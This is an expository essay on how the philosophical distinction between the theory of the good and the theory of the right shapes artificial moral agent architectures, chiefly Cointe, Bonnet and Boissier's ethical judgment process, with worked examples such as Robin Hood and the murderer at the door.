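# The theory of the good and the theory of the right as separate parts of artificial moral agents

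## The good and the right in ethics, and how the pair reached agent design

In moral philosophy, the theory of the good is an account of what is valuable, and the theory of the right is an account of what people ought to do. A person can have a settled view on one and be undecided about the other. The division appeared in computer science in 2016, when Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, in *Ethical Judgment of Agents’ Behaviors in Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed a design for artificial agents (programs that choose their own actions). In their design, one part holds values and moral rules, and a separate part uses them to determine what the agent should do. Other designers have since divided their agents along similar lines. Philosophers drew the division for reasons unrelated to software, and whether it is a sensible way to build a program depends partly on what those reasons were.

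### Two kinds of judgement

If an unforeseeable rockfall breaks a hiker's leg, her pain is bad, but nobody acted wrongly, because nobody chose the rockfall or could have prevented it. Suppose a man has promised to drive a friend to the airport, but spends the morning helping a neighbour clear her garage instead. Breaking the promise did some good, since the neighbour is pleased and her garage is clear, but most people would say he still acted wrongly.

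Cases like these are why philosophers keep two theories. Hurka, in *Value Theory*, separates them by what they apply to. The theory of the right sorts actions into right and wrong. The theory of the good, which he also calls the theory of value, sorts states of affairs into intrinsically good and intrinsically evil, where "intrinsically" means roughly "in itself, and not as a means to something else". Pleasure, knowledge and virtue are candidates for intrinsic goods, and pain and vice for intrinsic evils. The theory of the right is narrower because it applies only to what people voluntarily control, while anything that happens can have value. On Hurka's view, it is good when someone stumbles onto a valuable piece of knowledge or is born with a virtuous character, even though nobody did anything right.

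Philosophers call claims about what is good, bad or better *evaluative*, and claims about what morality requires, permits or forbids *deontic*. Goodness comes in degrees, as height does, so one outcome can be slightly or much better than another, whereas an act is usually either forbidden or not. Even a complete ranking of outcomes from best to worst therefore does not include any instruction about what to do.

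### How a theory joins the two

Turning a ranking of what is good into an instruction about what to do requires some link between the two. The American political philosopher John Rawls thought that the structure of an ethical theory depends largely on how it defines and connects the good and the right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022), a very common view in the mid-twentieth century was that moral theory is mostly for understanding these two notions and the links between them.

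The simplest way to link the good and the right is to work out what is good without mentioning right and wrong, and then define the right act as the one that brings about the most good. This is consequentialism, the family of views on which the rightness of an act depends only on how good its outcome is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) gives the classical version: everyone ought always to do whichever available act would make things best. If a function *V* gives each possible outcome its value, the consequentialist's whole theory of the right is that you should do the available act whose outcome has the highest *V*.

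All the specific content is in *V*, and people who agree completely about the right can still give opposite advice if they disagree about the good. As Hurka remarks, there is no point in telling people to promote the good without telling them what it is. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", for example, is an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to give its user the illusion, and therefore the pleasure, of any activity. A hedonist, who counts only pleasure as good and only pain as bad, would consider a life spent on the machine ideal. A perfectionist, who counts things like knowledge and achievement as good, would consider it close to worthless, because the user has mostly false beliefs and never achieves anything. A hedonist also has to say that a torturer's enjoyment of his work makes the situation better than if he felt nothing, and many people find that a good reason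 to drop hedonism.

(There is a trap in the wording here. "One should always do the best action" sounds like consequentialism, and philosophers have used it to argue for consequentialism, but its opponents can accept it too. How good a can opener is does not depend on how much better the world is for containing it. How good an action is *as an action* may not depend on that either. The consequentialist needs the stronger claim that the best action is the one with the best outcome.)

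Deontology is the family of views on which some acts are required or forbidden whether or not that yields the best outcome. In a well-known case that Judith Jarvis Thomson published in 1976, a transplant surgeon has five dying patients who each need a different organ, and could save them all by killing one healthy person who shares their rare blood type. Nearly everyone judges that the surgeon must not do it. A deontologist can agree with the consequentialist that five survivors make a better outcome than one, and so share the same *V*, but still forbid the killing. The two then have the same theory of the good and different theories of the right, the reverse of the hedonist and the perfectionist.

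Couldn't the consequentialist just adjust *V*? Up to a point, yes. Suppose the choice is between murdering one person and letting two die of natural causes. If a murder counts as at least twice as bad as an ordinary death, the consequentialist can say not to murder. But suppose that murdering one person would prevent two *murders*. Give a murder whatever badness you like, say *w*. The comparison is now *w* against 2*w*, and no choice of *w* reverses it. Many people think that one still ought not to murder. Philosophers call this an agent-centred constraint: a limit on what a person may do that holds even when crossing it would mean fewer crossings overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such constraints as the central objection in principle to classical consequentialism. (One reply is to let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person, and it is controversial.)

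Most deontologists also need a theory of the good, because they recognise some duty to bring about good outcomes, and that duty is empty until someone says which outcomes are good. Some also base the constraints themselves on value. Hurka describes a view on which the value of life creates a duty to preserve it and a separate, stronger duty not to destroy it. This view treats the good as something to respect as well as promote. Rawls thought that a doctrine that ignored consequences altogether would be irrational. Deontologists hold that the pursuit of the good has limits, and a few theories even define the good in terms of the right.

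Virtue ethics starts with character. Cointe and colleagues summarize it as the view that an agent is ethical if and only if it acts and thinks according to values such as wisdom, bravery and justice. It isn't obvious whether this belongs to the theory of the good or the theory of the right. Hurka discusses virtue under the good. On his account, if other people's pleasure is good, then wanting it and taking pleasure in it for its own sake is a further good, one level up, and benevolence consists in these attitudes. A known weakness of virtue ethics as a guide to action is that two opposite actions can each promote a different virtue.

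### The doctrine of double effect

Thomson's surgeon case has a companion, in which a trolley's brakes have failed and five people are on the track ahead. The driver can steer onto a side track, where there is one person. As in the hospital, the choice is between one death and five, but most people think it is permissible to turn the trolley, perhaps even obligatory. A theory of the right that only counts deaths treats both cases the same, and so does a flat ban on acts that lead to someone's death.

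The doctrine of double effect, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas, is one attempt at drawing the line. It is a test for acts that have both a good and a bad effect. Cointe and colleagues take their version from Alison McIntyre's encyclopedia article on the subject. Such an act is permissible only if it meets four conditions together:

1. The act in itself is good, or at least indifferent.
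2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one, and there is no way to get the good effect without the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. There is a reason grave enough, in proportion, to allow the bad effect.

Steering a trolley is an indifferent sort of act. The driver is trying to spare the five, and they would survive just as well if the side track were empty, so the one person's death contributes nothing to saving them. Five lives are a grave enough reason. The turn passes. The surgeon fails at the third condition, because the five patients live only by means of what kills the sixth person. (A stubborn surgeon might reply that the organs are the means and the death is only a by-product. Defenders of the doctrine have to describe the "means" broadly enough to block this, and it is harder than it looks.)

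The test's conditions require different kinds of information. The first requires a prior judgement of the act taken by itself. The second and third depend on intention and causation, which a ranking of outcomes does not contain. The fourth requires a theory of the good to weigh the effects against each other. A human judge fills in all this information without noticing, but a programmer has to enter it by hand or write code that works it out.

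### Programs with beliefs, desires and intentions

Most agents designed with this vocabulary are BDI agents, which are programs organised around beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are the program's stored information about the world, desires are states of affairs to bring about, and intentions are the desires that the program has committed to achieving. *Ethics and autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2017) calls BDI the most widely studied kind of agent model. The report comes from ETHICAA, the French research project that also funded the 2016 paper.

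The scheme goes back to two philosophers who were trying to explain human behaviour. Daniel Dennett argued that the best way to predict what people will do is to describe their behaviour in terms of mental properties, much as one predicts that a bird will fly off because it is aware of a cat. Michael Bratman divided practical reasoning, which ends in an action rather than a belief, into two stages. The first is deliberation, in which people weigh conflicting considerations for and against their options and settle on a state of affairs to aim at. The second is means-ends reasoning, in which they work out how to achieve it.

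Computer scientists turned this into logics in the early 1990s and then into programming languages. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, for instance, defined an intention step by step as a goal that the agent believes is unfulfilled, is prepared to act on, and keeps until it achieves the goal, learns that the goal is unachievable, or has some other reason to give it up. JACK, a commercial language that extends Java, has classes for belief sets, events and plans. Mental words such as "belief" and "intention" are names for data structures, and the designs discussed here do not depend on their being anything more.

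A hospital delivery robot, for example, might have the belief that the lift is out of order and the desires to bring medicine to a ward and to recharge. Deliberation selects the delivery, means-ends reasoning finds a route by the ramp, and the robot now has an intention. If the ramp leads through a room where someone is asleep, nothing in this scheme addresses whether that should count against the route. "Do not wake patients" could be added as a further desire, but it would then compete with recharging on equal terms.

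In 2006 Vincent Wiegel used JACK to build a "SophoLab" for running experiments on philosophical theories, and added a logic of obligation to the usual beliefs and desires. Helder Coelho and Antônio Carlos da Rocha Costa replied in 2009 that obligations were not enough to make a moral agent. They wanted a layered architecture in which emotions and conscious reasoning jointly produce a judgement. Coelho had already worked on agents with beliefs, *values* and goals, where the values stood for what the agent likes, as distinct from what it wants. Cointe and colleagues also kept moral values apart from desires, so that an agent explaining its conduct could separate what it wanted from what it took to be morally good. Unlike Coelho and Costa, they left emotions out, so that an agent could justify its behaviour entirely by its moral values, rules and principles.

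### What the earlier designs lacked

By 2016 many programs had some ethics in them. Cointe and colleagues sorted them into four groups and found something missing from each.

In what they call ethics by design, the designer anticipates every situation the agent may meet and programs a way to avoid unethical behaviour in each. Their example is an armed drone with the military rules of engagement built in. They grant that this can be a direct and safe way to implement rules. But the ethics exists only in the designer's head. The program contains the resulting rules but doesn't represent any value or principle, so there is no way to measure how similar two such programs are in their ethics, and the only principle one can build this way is the strict deontological one that the agent must obey the rules.

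Casuistry, as they use the term, relies on examples instead of the designer's foresight. Experts judge a large set of cases, and the program infers rules from their judgements and applies those rules to new cases. The same architecture can be used in any field, which is an advantage. However, experts still have to describe many situations, and the program may learn too little from the cases or fit them too closely, so nothing guarantees its behaviour. It also reasons by similarity to past cases instead of by deduction, and what it has learned is not stated explicitly.

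Other researchers took a principle that philosophers had already stated fairly precisely, such as Kant's categorical imperative or the doctrine of double effect, and translated it directly into a logic program. Cointe and colleagues praise this work for formalising theories of the right. Their complaint, the one that matters most for the division into good and right, is that it commonly treated the theory of the good as just a parameter. For example, a program for double effect would contain the doctrine's four conditions and take as input which effects are bad.

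They add that, as a consequence, such a program can judge an option by only one ethical principle, but this doesn't seem to follow. The program is confined to one principle because its programmer wrote only one, and a richer representation of the good wouldn't change that. One could even say that a program that takes the good as a parameter already separates it from the right, since a user can change the good without changing the right. But its representation of the good has no internal structure. It contains no named values and no rules that tie them to situations, so a second agent would have nothing to inspect or disagree with. The 2016 proposal therefore looks more like the first serious attempt to work out both theories in a program than the first to separate them.

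The remaining group, cognitive architectures, came closest to what they wanted. These designs explicitly represent every component of the agent, from beliefs, desires and intentions to heuristics and emotional mechanisms, and the agents can use explicit norms and justify their decisions. But nobody had implemented explicit reasoning about the ethics of *other* agents.

Cointe and colleagues also raise versions of that last point against ethics by design and casuistry, objecting that agents with different desires and principles would find it difficult to cooperate. This problem motivates the whole paper. Their field is multi-agent systems, in which many programs share resources, exchange data and act together, and most earlier work treated the other agents as part of the environment. An agent that has to decide whether to work with another agent, or to punish it, needs a way to judge the other's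 conduct.

### The case for two parts

They argue that an agent needs an explicit representation of ethics to understand another agent's ethics, drawing on theory of mind, the human ability to put oneself in someone else's place. The representation should also accommodate as many moral theories as possible, since there is no telling which ones other agents will have. They therefore divide it into a theory of the good, which consists of moral values and moral rules, and a theory of the right, which consists of ethical principles and an order of preference among them. They also expect this division to make the agent easier for people who are not specialists in artificial intelligence to configure, and to make it easier for the agent to communicate with other agents, including humans. The paper contains a small worked program but no trial with users, so the claim about non-specialists is untested.

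An agent is given several ethical principles, ranked by preference, because any single principle will sometimes fail to identify the best option. Cointe and colleagues call such a choice a dilemma, meaning one in which an ethical principle cannot indicate the best option, given a theory of the good. An agent with only one principle would then be stuck, but an agent with several can try another, and the ranking settles which principle counts for more when they disagree.

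Boissier and colleagues cite a philosophy textbook, Mark Timmons's *Moral Theory* (2002), for the distinction between the two theories, which they note are also called "theory of values" and "theories of right conduct". The first is about what has value. In his review of the textbook in *Book Notes*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2007) says that the second should state the nonmoral conditions an act must satisfy to be the right thing to do. Producing more pleasure than any alternative would be such a condition, but being fair would not, because calling an act fair is already a moral judgement. Timmons covers eight theories of right conduct, including utilitarianism, Kant's theory, natural-law theory and virtue ethics, and discusses rival views of intrinsic value along the way. Boissier and colleagues cite him again for the claim that a moral theory is incomplete if it leaves out either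 the theory of value or the theory of right conduct.

Cointe and colleagues did not adopt Timmons's conclusions. According to Heathwood, Timmons argues throughout the book for a limited pluralism: there are several basic duties or goods, and no master principle that could be written down determines which of them wins in a conflict, so people often need practical wisdom to decide. Heathwood objects that such a theory stops short of answering its own question and leaves people, including bigots and zealots, to intuit the rest. The difficulty is worse for a program, which has no practical wisdom unless somebody supplies it. The 2016 design addresses this with an order of preference, a written ranking of the kind that Timmons thinks morality doesn't have. Cointe and colleagues present it as one agent's preferences, not as the truth about ethics, and it ranks whole principles, whereas Timmons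 was discussing duties and goods. But somebody still has to choose the ranking, and the textbook offers no help with that.

The two terms also changed meaning when they were adopted in agent design. Cointe and colleagues explain the distinction with the example of a starving orphan who takes an apple from a supermarket. They say that stealing is immoral according to a theory of the good, but that this theft is acceptable according to a theory of the right. In their view, the theory of the right has to reconcile morals with the agent's desires and capacities, and the 2017 report adds laws to the list. Hurka's theory of the right would most naturally cover both claims about the orphan, since both are about an action. The first states a general duty, and the second is a verdict on a case where something outweighs it. Most of the philosophers in Timmons's book also wouldn't let an agent's desires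 count against its duties merely because the agent has them. The orphan's need is a moral consideration, whereas a wish to avoid trouble usually has little or no moral weight.

In the agent designs, the theory of the good contains the general valuations that the agent brings to every situation. The agent uses the theory of the right to reach a final judgement on a particular act, taking its desires and abilities into account as well. A rule such as "lying is evil" is therefore part of the program's theory of the good, although a philosopher would look for it in the theory of the right.

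## Values and moral rules: the agent's theory of the good

Cointe and colleagues call their 2016 design the *ethical judgment process*. It takes in the current state of the world and produces an assessment of the actions open to the agent. For simplicity they consider only single, immediate actions and leave longer plans aside. The design has five components:

1. The *awareness process* forms the agent's beliefs and desires from the state of the world.
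2. The *evaluation process* works out which actions the agent could perform and which ones would satisfy a desire.
3. The *goodness process* works out which actions are moral. It contains the agent's theory of the good.
4. The *rightness process* contains the theory of the right, and selects the rightful actions using the results of the other processes.
5. The *ontology* is a vocabulary. It lists the names of the moral values, such as "generosity", and the moral valuations, such as "immoral".

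All the agents in a system share the ontology, but each can have its own theory of the good. So two agents can both use the word "generosity" but disagree about which actions are generous.

### Possible actions and desired actions

Cointe and colleagues demonstrate the model with a small program about Robin Hood. They wrote it in Answer Set Programming, a logic programming method in which a solver finds the sets of facts consistent with stated rules. Its agents can give to, steal from, tax or court one another, or wait.

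The program has no working awareness process, so the programmer enters the beliefs and desires by hand. Robin believes that he is not poor, that Paul is poor and that Prince John is rich. A desire can be for an action, as when Robin desires to court Marian and to steal from anyone rich. It can also be for a state of affairs, whatever actions lead to it, as when Prince John desires to be rich and Friar Tuck desires to stay poor.

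In the evaluation process, each action has a set of conditions and a set of consequences. Giving, for example, requires that the giver is not poor, and it makes the recipient rich and the giver poor. This exaggerates the effects of charity but is enough for a demonstration. An action is possible if the agent's beliefs meet its conditions. It is desirable if the agent desires the action itself or one of its consequences. Stealing from Prince John and giving to Paul are both possible for Robin, but only stealing is desirable to him.

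In a longer French version of the paper, *Jugement éthique dans le processus de décision d'un agent BDI*, Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier (2017) point out that one action can be both desirable and undesirable, for example if the agent wants to do it but doesn't want what it leads to. An action could also be desirable merely because it makes another desired action possible.

### Value supports and moral rules

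The goodness process uses value supports and moral rules. A value support is a pair ⟨*s*, *v*⟩. Here *v* is a moral value, and *s* is itself a pair ⟨*a*, *w*⟩ of an action and a situation, where a situation is a set of beliefs and desires. The whole means that doing *a* in situation *w* promotes *v*. Cointe and colleagues give two examples, in which α stands for any agent and φ for any statement:

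⟨⟨give(α), {belief(poor(α))}⟩, generosity⟩

⟨⟨tell(α, φ), {belief(φ)}⟩, honesty⟩

The upper formula means that giving to an agent one believes to be poor promotes generosity. The lower one means that telling someone something one believes promotes honesty. A value can have several supports. Honesty might also cover speaking up when someone else believes the opposite of what one believes oneself, since keeping quiet would be lying by omission. (They gloss the honesty formula as *avoiding* telling something incompatible with one's own beliefs. This isn't quite what they wrote down. An agent that never speaks avoids every lie, but does nothing that the formula covers.)

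A moral rule is a triple ⟨*w*, *o*, *m*⟩. Again *w* is a situation. The object *o* is a pair of an action and a value, either of which the designer can leave blank, and *m* is the moral valuation that applies to the object when *w* holds. "Killing a human is immoral" and "being honest with a liar is quite good" become:

⟨{human(α)}, ⟨kill(α), _⟩, immoral⟩

⟨{liar(α)}, ⟨_, honesty⟩, quite good⟩

A rule about a value applies to actions by way of the value supports. Suppose an agent believes that Carl is a liar and that the shop is shut. Telling Carl that the shop is shut promotes honesty, by the value support. Honesty with a liar is quite good, by the moral rule. So telling Carl is quite good. (Read strictly, nothing in the triple requires the liar to be the person the agent is talking to. The Robin Hood program avoids this problem by carrying the names of both parties from step to step.)

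In the program, any gift to another agent is generous, while theft and taxation are the opposite of generous. A moral rule then makes a generous action moral if the recipient is poor. The formal example instead made the recipient's poverty part of the value support. If Robin gives to Prince John, the program therefore counts the gift as generous but not moral, whereas under the formal example it would not be generous. A designer evidently has some freedom over whether to put such a condition in the meaning of a value or in the moral rule that judges it, and the paper offers no guidance on how to choose.

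The goodness process produces a set of moral actions. Boissier and colleagues specify that an action belongs to this set if it satisfies at least one moral rule. For Robin, giving to Paul is moral and taxing Paul is not. An action can also be valued as "amoral", meaning that it is morally neutral, which Cointe and colleagues distinguish in the French version from having no information. Because an action is either in the set or outside it, any difference in degree is lost unless a later step goes back to the rules.

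### Why moral values are not desires

Cointe and colleagues note in a footnote that an action can be moral even if the agent neither desires it nor can perform it. The French version gives the example of saving the world. If *Am*, *Ad* and *Ac* are the sets of moral, desirable and possible actions, *Am* need not be a subset of *Ad* ∪ *Ac*.

This is because the goodness process examines every action the agent knows of, whether or not the action is desirable or possible. If it examined only desired actions, Robin would never recognize that giving to Paul is moral, and any agent would have moral views only about things it already wanted to do. Including impossible actions is less obviously useful, but an agent with no money today may have some tomorrow, and whether giving is moral shouldn't depend on whether the agent currently has money.

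The separation also helps an agent explain its conduct, which was the designers' reason for it. Cointe and colleagues contrast their model with the one in *Emotional range in value-sensitive deliberation* (Battaglino, Damiano and Lesmo, 2013), in which values serve only as sources of emotion and the agent chooses plans by anticipating those emotions. If Robin's desires and values were all on one list of goals, someone who saw him hand money to Paul and then inspected the list could not tell whether he likes giving or thinks it morally good.

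The separation is partial. The situations in value supports and moral rules can include desires as well as beliefs, so a designer could write a rule against giving gifts in the hope of a favour. A virtue theory that covers how an agent thinks as well as what it does needs something like this. The design only prevents the agent's desire for something from counting, by itself, as a moral reason for it.

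Hurka describes desire theories of value, which are popular among economists and equate the good in a person's life with getting whatever he or she desires. Philosophers who hold such a theory might still object that a theory of the good that ignores desires leaves out the good. The objection has some force against the Robin Hood program. If Friar Tuck counts as poor, the program labels a gift to him as moral, although it would make him rich and he wants to stay poor. But a designer could fix that by adding a condition about what the recipient wants, without merging Robin's values with his own desires. On an impartial version of the theory, Robin's desires are only one person's among many.

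### Where "lying is evil" belongs

The agent's theory of the good includes the rule "lying is evil", while Hurka lists the claim that lying is wrong among the things the theory of the right may contain. The two may not conflict, since "evil" and "wrong" are different words, but that depends on how one reads the rule.

It could be a claim about value, as it appears to be, in which case lying is bad in the way that pain is bad. Philosophers have made a similar claim about breaking promises. Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, imagines that keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for one person, and that breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. He thinks such a small gain would not justify breaking the promise. His main opponents were the ideal utilitarians, who held that the right act is the one that produces the most good, and who counted things like knowledge and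 virtue as good, as well as pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), some of them reply that breaking a promise is bad in itself. If the breach counts for, say, 50 units of evil, then breaking the promise yields only 951 units, and the ideal utilitarian can agree with Ross.

The agent doesn't treat lies as bad states of affairs, however. If they were, they would be bad whoever told them, and there would be something good about preventing other people's lies. A moral rule doesn't imply this. The rule about killing labels killing as immoral but gives no label to stopping a killer. Cointe and colleagues use a separate rule about preventing murders in another of their examples, where the agent is hiding someone from a murderer.

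The format also can't express some ordinary claims about value, such as that the pain of a hiker caught in a rockfall is bad even though nobody did anything. The object of a moral rule has to be an action or a value, and leaving both slots blank would presumably make every action bad whenever someone is in pain. A rule can take account of an action's consequences, but it still labels the action. In the French version, Cointe and colleagues describe moral rules as characterising states of the world or actions, yet their formal definition has no slot for a state as the thing judged. The abstract of Cointe's doctoral thesis, *Jugement éthique pour la décision et la coopération dans les systèmes multi-agents* (2017), more accurately presents the theory of the good as describing whether an agent's *actions* are good or bad.

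Another possibility is that "lying is evil" is a deontic rule, a prohibition, that the designers stored in the wrong part. A fair amount of evidence supports this. In the murderer example, the 2016 paper states the other moral rule as a command, "don't lie" (the French version rewords it as "lying is immoral"), and one of the agent's ethical principles concerns actions that a moral rule forbids. Cointe and colleagues also describe the model in Wiegel and van den Berg's *Combining moral theory, modal logic and MAS to create well-behaving artificial agents* (2009) as a way to implement a theory of the good. That model represents moral reasoning with deontic constraints, which philosophers would clearly place in the theory of the right.

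This design, however, has no better part for rules about specific actions. Cointe and colleagues remark that only moral rules, not ethical principles, can refer to specific actions. An ethical principle can require the agent to avoid whatever is immoral, but it can't mention lying, so any rule about lying has to go in with the values. Later designers found another place for such rules. Calling the moral rules prohibitions also leaves some things unexplained. It would be strange for a prohibition or a requirement to rate honesty as "quite good". And the starving orphan may take the apple even though stealing is immoral, so the rule against stealing can't by itself settle what he may do.

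That leaves a third reading, on which the rule states a reason against an act but doesn't settle whether the act is wrong. Ross developed this idea in detail.

### Ross's prima facie duties

Ross wanted to explain ordinary conflicts of duty. For example, if a man has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but could prevent a serious accident by not turning up, he should obviously prevent the accident. As Ross read Kant, the duty to keep promises never gives way to duties like relieving distress. The ideal utilitarians recognised only one duty, to produce as much good as possible. Ross thought that both views were too simple, and that the man has *prima facie* duties both to keep his promise and to help.

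An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a morally significant kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be a duty if it were of no other morally significant kind. *Duty proper* is what the person actually ought to do, and it depends on all the morally significant kinds that the act belongs to. Ross apologised for the term "prima facie duty" because it wrongly suggests a kind of duty, and one that may turn out to be only apparent. The promise is a real consideration in favour of turning up even when another consideration outweighs it, which is why the man feels compunction about breaking it and owes his friend something to make up for it.

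Lying works in the same way. A deliberately untrue remark tends to be wrong because it is deliberately untrue, but it can still be the right thing to say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross thought it permissible to lie to a would-be murderer who asks where one's friend is. He derived the duty not to lie from the duty not to injure others and from the implicit promise to speak truthfully that people make by entering into conversation, so he did not regard it as basic.

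Moral rules in the agent design closely resemble Ross's prima facie duties. According to Ross, a single component of an act's nature can make it prima facie right or wrong, but whether it is a duty proper depends on its whole nature. A moral rule likewise applies whenever the conditions in its situation hold, whatever else is true. The rule about killing, for example, has the single condition that the victim is human. Other rules may give the same act the opposite valuation, and the rightness process then reaches a verdict. The orphan's theft is still immoral even when it is acceptable, just as breaking a promise is still prima facie wrong even when it is a duty. The resemblance to Ross also helps make sense of "quite good", because considerations can be stronger or weaker.

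If this is the best reading, as it seems to be, the agents' division is closer to Ross's than to the division between the good and the right. Both of Ross's notions belong to his theory of the *right*. His theory of the good is a separate list of things that are valuable in themselves: virtue, knowledge, pleasure, and the distribution of happiness in proportion to merit. The list affects what people should do mainly through one prima facie duty, beneficence, which is the duty to bring about as much of these goods as possible. A program that followed Ross would need a store of goods, a store of prima facie duties and a way to reach a verdict from the duties. The ethical judgment process has counterparts of the duties and the verdict, but no store of goods. Its moral values don't serve as one, since they attach to actions, and Boissier and colleagues define a moral value as one that concerns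 the conditions of right and wrong conduct.

The match with Ross is imperfect. His duties have weight, so a trivial promise gives way to the duty to help in a serious accident, while a solemn promise might not give way to a small kindness. The goodness process reduces everything to a set of moral actions, and Cointe and colleagues acknowledge that the model is still qualitative. The Robin Hood program also handles conflicts badly, and conflicts are central to Ross's theory. It uses a minus sign to state that an action is explicitly not moral, and in Answer Set Programming no consistent set of facts can contain both a statement and its explicit denial. If one rule made a theft moral and another made it not moral, the solver would find no answer. This flaw is limited to the demonstration, because the model's formal definition of a moral rule does not have the problem.

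A bigger difference is that Ross weighs only moral considerations, while an agent's rightness process weighs its desires together with its morals. In his later work, Ross called the pursuit of one's own pleasure "morally entirely colourless", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. He also held, much as Timmons does, that no principle allows us to deduce that an act is right on the whole. He compared the judgement to deciding how beautiful a poem is, given that it is beautiful in some respects and not in others. The agents differ from both philosophers here because they use ranked principles.

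### Virtue, duty and consequence appear twice

Cointe and colleagues sort moral theories into the usual three families, and they do so in two different places. When they introduce ethical principles, the families are accounts of when an agent is ethical. Later, in the description of the goodness process, the same families return as styles of moral rule:

- A virtue approach uses general rules about values, such as "Being generous is good".
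- A deontological approach uses specific rules about actions. The example is from a code of ethics for journalists, who should refuse favoured treatment to advertisers and donors.
- A consequentialist approach uses rules about states and consequences. The example is an article of the French code of medical ethics, which tells physicians to refrain from any act likely to discredit the profession, even outside their work.

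The physicians' rule is an odd choice because it states a duty, even though it mentions a likely result. The article forbids the act outright, whereas a consequentialist would weigh the discredit against the act's other consequences and sometimes accept it.

Calling one of these agents "deontological" is ambiguous because the term can describe its moral rules, its ethical principles, or both. The rules might be about specific actions, and one of the principles might forbid anything immoral. A designer can also mix families of ethical theory, for instance by combining rules about generosity and honesty with a principle that forbids whatever the rules condemn. Such a mixture is coherent because the rules determine which features of an action matter, while the principle determines what the agent does about them.

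But then the choice between virtue, duty and consequence is no longer a choice within the theory of the right. A designer could not turn a deontological agent into a consequentialist one by exchanging the ethical principles alone, because a consequentialist principle has to compare outcomes by how good they are, and the goodness process provides a set of moral actions instead. The designer would also have to rewrite the moral rules so that they depended on consequences, which would put much of the theory of the right inside the theory of the good.

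### The defence of the label

*Ethics-based Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, a later paper by the same designers, still uses "theory of good" for how values and moral rules are defined. Their best argument for the label is in the French version, where Cointe and colleagues write that the theory of the good indicates why an action is moral or not in a given situation, while the theory of the right can identify an action as right only by comparing it with the other actions available. They extend the orphan example to show this. If the orphan could get the apple honestly, stealing it would no longer be right, though it would be just as immoral as before. They add that moral rules can contradict one another, so an agent needs a further level of reasoning in any case.

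This distinction is real, and it works as a rough guide to what belongs in each part of the agent. It is also useful for a programmer, who can write "stealing is immoral" without knowing what else the agent will be able to do. The design doesn't follow it perfectly, though. A rule's situation can include beliefs about the alternatives, so someone could write "stealing is immoral if there is an honest way to get the thing". And one of the ethical principles in the French version approves any possible action that breaks no moral rule, so the agent can apply it without considering the other options. The agent compares them only when it applies its ranking of principles.

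It does not show that the moral rules are a theory of the good, though. Ross's duty proper is comparative in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the right act is the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness among the acts open to the person. The designers' criterion also gives a strange result for absolute prohibitions. A deontologist's ban on killing one patient to save five holds whatever the alternatives are, so the criterion would place it in the theory of the good. Yet a deontologist and a consequentialist can share a theory of the good and still disagree about the surgeon case. For the same reason, a user who gives one of these agents a new theory of the good, expecting to change only what it values, may also change what it treats as forbidden.

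## Ethical principles and preferences among them: the agent's theory of the right

The labels that moral rules attach to an action can conflict, and they take no account of what the agent wants or is able to do. The rightness process brings all of this together and reaches a verdict. Cointe and colleagues define it as a tuple ⟨*P*, ≻, *Ar*, *EE*, *J*⟩. *P* is the agent's store of ethical principles, ≻ is its order of preference among them, and *Ar* is the resulting set of rightful actions. Two functions produce that set:

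1. *EE*, the evaluation of ethics, tests every action against every principle. Its output is a table with a row for each action, a column for each principle, and true or false in each cell.
2. *J*, the judgment, combines the table with the preference order and selects the rightful actions.

An ethical principle is a function that takes the agent's actions, beliefs, desires, moral rules and values and returns true or false for a given action. Each principle is supposed to represent a philosophical theory, but it can be as simple as "it is right to do anything possible, desired and not immoral".

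These definitions don't quite match. *EE* is defined to receive only the set of moral actions from the goodness process, meaning those that satisfy at least one moral rule. But an action can satisfy one rule and break another, and a principle against breaking any rule needs both facts. The definition of a principle solves this by including the moral rules as an input. So the theory of the right has access to the contents of the theory of the good as well as its results.

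### The murderer at the door

Cointe and colleagues illustrate the process with a case adapted from Benjamin Constant, who used it against Kant. Agent A is hiding in B's house from agent C. C asks B where A is, intending to kill A, and threatens to kill B if B doesn't cooperate. B has two moral rules, "prevent murders" and "don't lie", and a desire to avoid trouble with C. B can tell the truth, lie or refuse to answer, and has three ethical principles:

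- **P1:** If an action is possible and at least one moral rule or desire motivates it, do it.
- **P2:** If at least one moral rule forbids an action, avoid it.
- **P3:** Satisfy the doctrine of double effect.

| Action | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the truth | true | false | true |
| Lie | true | false | false |
| Refuse to answer | true | true | true |

Telling the truth breaks the rule about murders and lying breaks the rule about lies, so both fail P2. Refusing breaks neither rule. Cointe and colleagues state the values for P3 without deriving them from the four conditions of the doctrine.

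As worded, P1 would command B to tell the truth, lie and refuse all at once, but "true" can't mean that the action is required. *Coopération entre agents autonomes fondée sur l'éthique* (Cointe, Bonnet and Boissier, 2017), the slides for a later talk, replaced "do it" with "it is right", which suggests that "true" means something closer to "acceptable".

B prefers P3 to P2 and P2 to P1. Lying fails P3, so it is ruled out. Telling the truth and refusing both satisfy P3, so a lexicographic tie-break compares them on P2, the next most preferred principle, just as alphabetical order compares the second letters of two words when the first letters match. Refusing satisfies P2 and telling the truth doesn't, so refusing is the rightful action. Without the tie-break, B would face a dilemma, because telling the truth, which gives A away, would be as rightful as refusing.

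The example is a weak test of the preference order because refusing satisfies all three principles. With the tie-break, refusing is selected under all six possible orders. The order matters only without the tie-break, when putting P1 first leaves all three actions rightful, putting P2 first leaves only refusing, and putting P3 first leaves two.

In the French version, Cointe and colleagues change the details. B's rules are now that endangering others is immoral and that lying is immoral, and B knows that C will kill B instead of A if B refuses to answer. There are only two principles. An action satisfies the preferred one if it is possible and at least one rule or desire motivates it, and satisfies the other if it is possible and breaks no moral rule. All three actions satisfy the preferred principle, only refusing satisfies the other, and the tie-break again selects refusing. (Cointe and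 colleagues remark that without a tie-break there could be a dilemma between telling the truth and refusing. By their own table, lying would be part of it too.)

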